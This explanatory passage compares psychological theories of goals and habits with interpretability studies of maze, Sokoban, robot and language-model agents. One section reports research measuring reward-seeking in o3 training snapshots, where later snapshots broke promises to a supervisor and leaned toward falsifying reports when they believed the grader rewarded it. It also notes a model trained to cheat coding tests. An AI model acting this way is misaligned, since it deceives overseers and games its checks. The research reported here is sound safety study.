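Each key on each machine gave a reward either 70% or 20% of the time. These chances could change at random during the experiment, but the links between the first keys and the machines stayed fixed.

Suppose someone presses left, gets the blue machine (the rare result) and wins. For simplicity, each machine has a single value, all values start at 0.5, a win counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.4. A model-free system raises the value of the left key to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The right key stays at 0.5, so the system presses left again.

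A model-based system instead raises the value of the blue machine to 0.7 and then works out what each key is worth:

- Left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

It switches to the right key, even though it just won after pressing left, because the right key is the better way to reach the blue machine. The same calculation gives these predictions for the next first choice in the other cases.

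| Previous trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Usual machine, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare machine, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual machine, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare machine, no win | Switch | Repeat |

People's choices reflected a mixture of model-free and model-based control. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice whichever machine had appeared, as model-free control predicts. But winning had a larger effect after the usual machine than after the rare one, as model-based control predicts.

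### Passing the test without planning

A system can be sensitive to outcomes without looking ahead step by step. The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, stores how much time a system can expect to spend in each future state. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting from s, with later visits usually counting for less, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

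where R(s′) is the reward in state s′ and the sum runs over all states. Because the expected visits and the rewards are separate, the system can combine old predictions with new rewards.

Suppose a building's left door leads through a hall to a café with a value of 10, and its right door leads through another hall to a library with a value of 1. The system expects the left door to lead to one visit to the café and none to the library, so it values that door at 10. By the same calculation, it values the right door at 1. If the café closes and its value drops to 0, the left door's value also drops to 0, and the system passes a devaluation test by immediately choosing the right door.

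Now suppose the café stays open but builders swap the corridors, so that the left hall leads to the library and the right hall to the café. The system learns this by starting in each hall, without going through the doors. A model-based system can combine what it knows about where each door leads with what it has learned about the halls, and choose the right-hand door. A system that uses the successor representation still predicts a visit to the café from the left door, because it hasn't gone through that door since the change. It therefore goes left and ends up in the library.

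Devaluation changes the reward but not the routes to it, so it can't distinguish these two systems. The two-step task can't either, because a system that had stored "70% red, 30% blue" for the left key and the reverse for the right would get the same 0.56 and 0.64 as in the worked example. Sensitivity to an outcome's value is therefore evidence that a system represents the outcome, but not that it plans how to get there.

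The method a network uses affects what researchers should look for inside it. If the network uses only model-free values, a probe might find how good an action is but shouldn't find which outcome makes it good. With either of the other methods, a probe should be able to find the outcome. To tell those two methods apart, researchers could teach the network that the route has changed partway along, then test whether its first step changes before it has practised the whole route or updated its stored predictions some other way.

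### When a sequence looks like a habit

Dezfouli and Balleine proposed another explanation for the apparently model-free choices in the two-step task. People may join two key presses into a chunk and decide whether to perform the whole sequence. (In Soar, "chunk" means a learned rule, and in ACT-R it means a stored fact.) If someone presses left, then right, and wins, they may repeat left-right on the next trial. Like a model-free choice, their first press doesn't depend on which machine appeared on the previous trial, but they chose the sequence because it led to a reward.

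The two explanations predict different things about the second key press. If people act in sequences, those who repeat the first press should tend to repeat the second, even when the other machine appears. Dezfouli and Balleine looked at trials where the machine had changed since the trial before. After a win, people who repeated their first press were also more likely to repeat their second. Winning by itself didn't have this effect, so people weren't just assuming that a good key on one machine would be good on the other. Models with sequences also fitted the choices better than models in which the two systems compete at each step. Dezfouli and Balleine accept that this doesn't rule out every model-free account.

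An action in the middle of a sequence can therefore look unresponsive to its outcome even if a goal-directed process selected the whole sequence. In a network that worked this way, researchers might find the goal's influence when the sequence begins but not during later steps.

In their 2019 paper, Balleine and Dezfouli also object to how researchers identify habits. Researchers usually infer a habit when devaluing the outcome doesn't change a person's behavior. But people who are confused, forgetful or unable to connect what they know with what they want could behave the same way. In people with addictions, psychiatric conditions or brain damage, what looks like a strong habit may be a faulty goal-directed system. Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that the two-step task solves this problem, because it is hard to know how accurately participants have learned the links between keys and machines.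 Researchers also disagree about how to measure habits. Some ask people how automatic an action feels, and others time how quickly they do it.

### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. The model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two look the same.

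Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, developed a way to separate them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe changing models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and measuring how the models' behaviour changed. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

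To change these beliefs, they trained models on fictional news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents. They used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't imitate behaviour described in them. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

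Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, users prefer list comprehensions and the grader rewards loops. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

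A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the users' preference. The two preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it and write comprehensions to please them. Models had made this kind of inference in preliminary experiments.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law on three matters of coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps in conflicts between the other parties changed much less. The rise was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

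They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest snapshots broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
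|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second evaluation, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, the difference was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other evaluations, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On comprehensions, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

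### What the language model test can tell us

The late o3 snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what the model believed the grader rewarded, so it was not a fixed pattern of behavior. The model received no reward while Højmark and colleagues tested it, just as the rats received no food during their test, so it couldn't have learned its answers there.

More training made the o3 snapshots more sensitive to beliefs about reward, but it made Adams's rats less sensitive to the value of their reward. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two tests change different things. They may differ because the rats repeated one action for one reward, while a language model is trained on many tasks in which different answers earn a high score. But the o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

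In the terms used for rats, Højmark and colleagues changed the belief about which action earns approval but not the value of approval. A crossed test of goal and belief would change both. Without such a test, the results fit either a model that represents approval as an outcome and works out how to get it or one that has learned a general rule to do whatever graders prefer. Such a rule would apply to any preference the model learned about, as Pengi's routine applied to any bee its marker picked out. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model treats approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

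A low score would be hard to interpret, because a model sometimes fails to recall the documents during a complex task. Højmark and colleagues must also assume that the extra training changed the model's beliefs about the grader and nothing else that mattered.

Behaviour alone can't show where in the network these beliefs have their effect. Højmark and colleagues point to more direct evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic steered the model against an internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests that the representation influences the model's behaviour, but it could be either part of a plan to win approval or a cue for a learned response.

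## Whether a goal can be separated and changed: game-playing networks

Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's behaviour by steering it, but in a model of that size it is very hard to trace everything that happens between an edit and an action. Researchers can trace much more of it in small networks that play simple games. These networks allow a first test of whether a trained network holds its goal separately from its skills, so that someone can change one and keep the other. If the network works like Soar, replacing one state should be enough to change the goal. If it works like Botvinick and Plaut's model, there would be no separate goal to replace, and if it works like Pengi, an edit could only point the same routine at another object.

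### Cheese in the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers an agent through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always placed within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. Getting to the cheese and getting to the corner therefore fitted the reward about equally well as goals. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a network competently pursues an outcome its designers didn't intend because that outcome coincided with the intended one during training.

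The network is convolutional, so each layer applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every position in the image. This produces a stack of channels, each a map of activations laid out like the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each 16 by 16 positions. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, looked at how the maps changed, and picked out 11 channels whose strong activations followed the cheese.

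They then used activation patching to test whether these channels affected behaviour. In each of 200 mazes, they looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. When they replaced the 11 channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese. The difference was smaller when averaged over all the open squares in 30 mazes, where patching shifted the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and 0.88% when it matched.

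Mini and colleagues changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set one position in one cheese channel to a high value, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. They could easily send it to squares near the route towards the top-right corner, but had difficulty sending it to squares far from that route.

To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and calculated the average probability of each move along the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. At 0.65 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move path without a wrong turn only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't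 find.

### More than one goal

Neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes this network well. In about 5,200 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the choice point to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The choice therefore depends on the maze in a fairly regular way.

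The agent seemed more likely to pursue cheese that was close to the choice point in a straight line, even when the number of steps was the same, as if the sight of nearby cheese set off the pursuit. This counts against a single goal in which the network values the cheese at one amount and the corner at another, and subtracts a cost for each step. The agent can't walk through walls, so if it had that goal, straight-line distance shouldn't matter once we know the number of steps. The evidence is modest, since leaving straight-line distance out of the prediction lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

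Steering gives a better reason to speak of several goals. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a version in which a path reached further into the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and adding the top-right vector drew it towards the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects. If a single quantity controlled the choice, the effects of the two edits should have been harder to tell apart. But each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner.

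Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are redundant, distributed and retargetable. The evidence fits "redundant" and "distributed", but "retargetable" needs a qualification. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the vector seems to encode that there is cheese in a certain place. Pengi's marker did the same for a bee. The edits made the agent go to a different square, as if the cheese were there, but they didn't make it use its maze-solving skill to avoid cheese or fetch something else.

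So the cheese channels fit the situated account better than they fit Soar's. The pull towards the corner is harder to classify, because the agent heads there even when the corner contains no cheese. The network might represent the corner as a destination, or it might just have a habit of going up and to the right. The top-right vector would work in either case.

Langosco and colleagues also trained versions of the network with larger and smaller cheese regions. When the region was only one or two squares wide, the network didn't pursue cheese far from the corner at all. Tracking the cheese separately from the corner would have helped it very little during training.

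### Reading a plan from the board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled board until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on this game plans its moves. "Model-free" means that the designers didn't give the network a model of the game to search with, but the network could still have learned something like one.

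Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019. Its three recurrent layers run three times before every move, and their activations carry over to the next move. Each layer has 32 channels, each laid out like the board.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Probes that used only the 32 activations at a square did far better than probes that used the board itself, and adding the activations at neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores each intended move at the square where the move will happen, instead of mixing everything together as the coffee-making network did.

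Together, the answers for all the squares form a plan, with lines of arrows leading from boxes to targets. The lines grow over the first few moves, some forwards from a box and some backwards from a target. Sometimes the network first routes two boxes to the same target and then reroutes one. When Bush and colleagues placed a wall across a planned route, the network found another way. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed its plan in only some levels.

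They also showed the network boards with no agent on them, so its actions could have no effect. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan later faded. The planning seems to start whenever the board has boxes and targets.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and mirroring them gave 200 levels of each kind. By default, the network chose the short option. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the probe's vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random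 vectors of about the same size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on average, and their results varied a lot from one set to another. The comparison is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where the random vectors almost never worked.

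These levels were specially made with two obvious options. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on a network of the same design, using difficult levels from a standard collection. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the box went the new way 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box.

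The lower figure may be evidence about the goal. The edits seemed to work only when the new direction didn't lead to an obvious dead end, so the network might have been rejecting moves that would ruin the level. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest a more mundane explanation. They had edited only one square, and the plan stored at the other squares may have contradicted the edit.

In both studies, the researchers changed the route but not the goal. In Bush and colleagues' successful trials, every box still ended up on a target. In the 2024 study, the network usually found a better plan as soon as the editing stopped, and followed it. The goal program for the Tower of Hanoi recovered in the same way after somebody moved a disc.

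Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to edit something closer to a subgoal, using a probe trained to predict which target the network would fill next. Its F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 54 out of 100, compared with 86 for the probe for box directions. Editing the activations with it changed the behaviour as intended only 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% in the best case. Based on Soar, we would expect a state that stands for "fill this target next" and directs the pushing. A weak probe could have missed such a state, but the result doesn't support the idea that one exists.

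### How the network extends a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the network from the 2024 study and found they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and classified 59 as path channels. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a strong activation at a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right.

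They tested these labels by editing the channels to change the agent's next action, using 10,000 moves. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly better than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the channels that hold the agent's own path worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which helps explain the lower success rate. Editing the channels that hold just the next action worked almost 100% of the time, as we'd expect so close to the output.

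Because each path channel has a clear meaning, the researchers could also read the kernels that connect them. The network builds its plan roughly like this:

1. Kernels that read the board switch on path activations next to boxes and targets.
2. Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Kernels that continue straight on are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a path turns mainly when something blocks it.
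3. Obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels carry these back along a path that has run into a wall, which erases its last few steps and lets another path grow.
4. When paths in different directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third and fourth steps by disrupting them. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative activations positive, the neighbouring part of the path survived in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves and 49% in channels for moves within about ten steps. They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points.

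Their account doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan.

The separate channels for near and distant moves let the network hold a later move while it makes an earlier one, which human memory also has to do. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over. The postponed push stays readable throughout, whereas under ACT-R it would be expected to fade and need a cue to bring it back.

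### What plays the part of the goal

In this network, the plan is the set of active squares in the path channels. It reaches much further ahead than anything in Pengi, since the probe in the 2024 study could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. For the maze network, by contrast, Mini and colleagues describe the places the agent is drawn toward, but not a stored route.

Evaluation is harder to locate. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each rival plan and couldn't find one. The 2025 study argues that the path activations do part of the evaluation themselves, because the network keeps the path with stronger activations and drops the weaker one. But activation strength doesn't measure how good a path is. The researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose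 the longer route. With three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

The network normally takes the path that connects first. Paths grow one square at a time, so this is usually the shortest path, but nothing in the path channels compares lengths. Anyone who watched ordinary games would still conclude that the network prefers short routes, especially as training penalised every move. It took an artificial starting state to reveal that this preference is only a regularity in the network's behaviour.

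The goal of getting boxes onto targets has no channel of its own either. It is implicit in the kernels that start paths at boxes and targets and connect them. These kernels are weights, which stay the same in every game, so researchers have no activation to overwrite if they want the network to, for example, line the boxes up along a wall. They could specify each box's route to the wall square by square, but then they would be supplying the plan as well as the goal.

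Changing the skill while keeping the goal is easier. The original network could solve one type of zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares, because the paths it planned faded before they connected. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network solved these levels up to 25 by 25 squares, still by pushing boxes to targets.

They present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that uses its own internal reasoning to pursue a goal, which may not be the one its designers intended. The evidence that the network plans internally is strong, but a developer would not find an explicit representation of its goal to correct.

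### Stored, or read afresh

Another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues bears on whether the network stores its targets between moves. They erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, by 41.3% for a random 37 of those channels, and by only 10.5% for the 37 channels outside the path group. Those last 37 include the eight that mainly mark where things are, especially the targets.

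So the network relies heavily on remembered routes and very little on remembered targets. It seems to read the targets again from the board, which is fed into every layer on every pass. VanLehn and Ball proposed something similar for people, who they thought reconstruct goals from the state of a puzzle. The experiment doesn't settle whether the network works this way, because a remembered route already ends at its target. A cleaner test would be to erase a target from the input once the plan had formed and check whether the box still reached that spot.

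Even the plan doesn't have to be stored. The 2024 study included a network with no memory, which has to work everything out again before each move. A probe could read the future box directions from it almost as well (F1 score of 84.5).

The Sokoban results therefore partly support both kinds of theory. The plan is explicit and has a definite location, which a Soar modeller would hope to find but the coffee-making network would not lead us to expect. The goal behind the plan is not a separate state, which fits the theories that don't include one.

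### When the goal can vary

Both games showed the goal on the screen, and training always rewarded the same outcome. Neither network therefore needed the flexibility that Newell and colleagues gave as a reason for storing goals separately. Not finding a replaceable goal in these networks is weak evidence about systems that take on a new task with every request, or about planning in text, where the goal isn't displayed in advance.

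Some robot controllers are closer to that case. They take in camera images and a written instruction, and the same scene may allow several tasks. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the activations at one layer to match those the real instruction had produced. This made the robot carry out the chosen task in four of the models, but not in a fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. In one of the four, π0.5, the goal was a single direction in the activations, shared across the positions of the instruction's words.

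That looks more like a goal stored separately from skills than anything in the maze or Sokoban networks. But the researchers derived the edit from runs in the same scene with the true instruction, so it restored a goal the robot could already pursue there. They didn't test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

Supplying the goal as an input doesn't guarantee that the network represents it as intended, either. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that receives its goal this way. The agent went to the nearest region that its network represented as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

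## Whether a goal that can be decoded also guides action: a language model agent

When a language model receives its task in words, the goal is part of its input, so we should expect traces of the goal in its activations whether or not they affect what it does. Two studies looked at this in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. In both, the model moves an agent around a grid shown as text, with one symbol per square for walls, open spaces, the agent and the goal. It reasons in writing, picks one move, and then gets the updated grid. The researchers could read a good deal about the task from the model's activations, but they had much less success changing its moves by editing those activations.

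### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using grids that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. The model chose fewer good moves as the grids got bigger and the walls denser, but reflecting a grid, rotating it, transposing it or swapping the agent with the goal made no statistically significant difference. The maze network that headed for the top-right corner would probably have failed this test. Passing it is only modest evidence for a represented goal, because a system that just reacts to the goal symbol's position would pass too.

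In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, one passing a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt's long explanation of how keys open doors may also have contributed. Either way, the model's attraction to the key looks like a behavioural regularity that competes with the goal in the instructions.

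### A blurred map

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens and computes activations for each token at every layer. Arghal and colleagues gave a probe the activations of the last three tokens before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one square, and the probe predicted what was on that square. They repeated this for every square to produce a map.

On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, labelled 39.1% of the squares correctly. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, labelled 75.7% correctly. The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal square correctly 83–99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guess at the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

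The researchers infer that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form, but the linear probe's failure doesn't show this. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to one from the square's coordinates, so it can't test whether those coordinates match the goal location encoded in the activations. It would fail even if the model stored the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible way.

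It is also unclear whether the map contains a goal representation. Like Pengi's marker, it picks out a thing on the board, and the researchers supplied the label "goal", which is Rajcic and Søgaard's objection to probes. The probe located the goal better than it located walls, and Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps what matters for the task. But the goal may be easier to locate simply because each grid has only one goal and many walls. The useless key would make a good control, because if a probe could locate it just as well, finding the goal on the map would be poor evidence that the model was pursuing the goal.

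### Do the model's mistakes fit the map?

If the model makes wrong moves because it has misplaced something on the grid, those moves should be right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

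However, the reverse comparison weakens this conclusion. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, 61–87% were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87% against 82.5% for the map. The model must therefore have had better information than the probe recovered, so the probe caused some of the map's errors. Chance also plays a part, because with only four possible moves, shifting the goal by a square or two will sometimes turn a wrong move into a right one. The 57.9% would be easier to interpret if compared with the figure for maps with random errors of the same size.

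Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning. For sequences of five or more moves, predictions from the activations before reasoning were more accurate. The decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A larger decoder wasn't consistently more accurate, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself.

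That is decent evidence that the activations carry information about later moves, but not that the model had planned them. The model chose its moves one at a time, with new reasoning for each. Knowing roughly where the agent and the goal were is enough to guess several moves ahead, and the decoder may have relied on that information.

### How a probe can succeed on unused information

The probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict the tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which tag goes with which word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy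 on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task. The test with random tags shows that the largest one can learn almost anything, so its success is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang warn that nonlinear probes with hundreds of hidden units are bigger than they need to be. The grid-map probe was that size, and Arghal and colleagues didn't test it on random labels.

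It is less clear how to design control tasks for anything larger than single words, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe's accuracy on a control task's random tags also depends partly on the network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. For the grid map, it might be simpler to train the same probe on an untrained copy of GPT-OSS-20B and see how much of the map it still recovers.

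The other possibility is that the information is in the activations but the network doesn't use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes such properties. As Belinkov explains, the researchers trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. No control task can detect this problem, because the activations do contain the information. Researchers have to change the activations to test whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced one such method, which removes the property and checks whether the model's predictions change.

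A single probe can draw on both information the model uses and information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that detects true statements from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activations down into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

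### The belief–action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, wanted to measure how well the model's moves fit the information available to it. They recorded 200 runs on a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. Probes estimated how likely the model thought each possible state was, including the agent's position. The researchers then worked out how much the model seemed to value each state, by finding the values that best explained its own moves. The gap is

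R = max over a′ of [Σ q(s) g(s, a′)] − Σ q(s) g(s, a)

where a is the move the model made, q(s) is the probability it gives to state s, and g(s, a) is the value of the state that move a leads to from s. The first term is the expected value of the best available move, and the second is the expected value of the actual one.

Suppose, with invented values, that the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is on square P and a 20% chance that it is on square Q, and that only two moves are possible.

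| Move | Value from P | Value from Q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4. If it moves up, the gap is zero, even if the agent is really on Q and should have gone right. The gap therefore measures whether a move fits the model's beliefs and values, not whether it is a good move.

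Okcu and colleagues found that the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The accuracy of the probe for the agent's exact position also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. They conclude that reasoning can make the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

The main weakness is that the values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25% right. If the values fit badly, even a perfectly consistent agent could appear to have a large gap, so part of the fall in the gap after reasoning may reflect the better fit.

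Asking the model direct questions gave clearer evidence. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These are only three examples, chosen because they were failures, but a larger test points the same way. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured and what it reported about nearby walls, the key and the door. The favoured move changed 682 times. At least one of the six reports changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of these.

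### Editing activations and inserting a sentence

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice. They edited the activations of up to twelve tokens at the end of the reasoning so far and asked the model for a move immediately. In a separate experiment, instead of editing activations, they added a sentence to the reasoning claiming that another look at the grid showed the model's second choice was correct.

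| Intervention | Model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Steering along a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Steering along a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replacing all the activations in the window | 20.8% |
| Inserting one sentence | 62.5–100% |

The sentence always worked when the model gave its eventual move less than a 70% chance, and worked 62.5% of the time when it gave that move at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with a whole stretch of reasoning from another, the model gave a 60–67% chance to the move that matched the reasoning and 13–17% to the move that matched the prompt. This fits the idea that reasoning text serves as the model's working memory.

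The probe that worked well on the activations in this window predicted how strongly the model favoured one move over the others, not which move it favoured. The steering tried to change which move the model chose. A model could store these separately, so the failure of one edit doesn't show that the information the probe found has no effect on the model's decision.

The inserted sentence can affect the next move only by changing the model's activations. Some change to the activations therefore does redirect the model, and the targeted edits did not make that change.

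### Why a failed edit proves little

The network may store the same information in several places. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct move, and copied activations from one run to the other. They copied activations for all the grid tokens, for just the changed squares, and for the tokens their probes had read. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, for either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer.

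Later tokens can draw on earlier ones at every layer, so after an edit to one layer, the original information could still reach the answer through the others. Patching every layer instead replaces all the activations for the grid, which is close to showing the model a different grid, so it hardly narrows down where the goal information is or what form it takes.

An edit can also have the wrong form. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) lists several possible reasons for a failed edit. The network may spread the information out or encode it nonlinearly, the probe may miss part of it, or the edit may produce activations unlike any that normally occur. In that study, a steering test failed a check set beforehand, and the researchers drew no conclusion from it in either direction. Even an edit at the right location may not be enough. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports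 that pushing activations along linear directions at a site already verified as causal had a measurable but insufficient effect.

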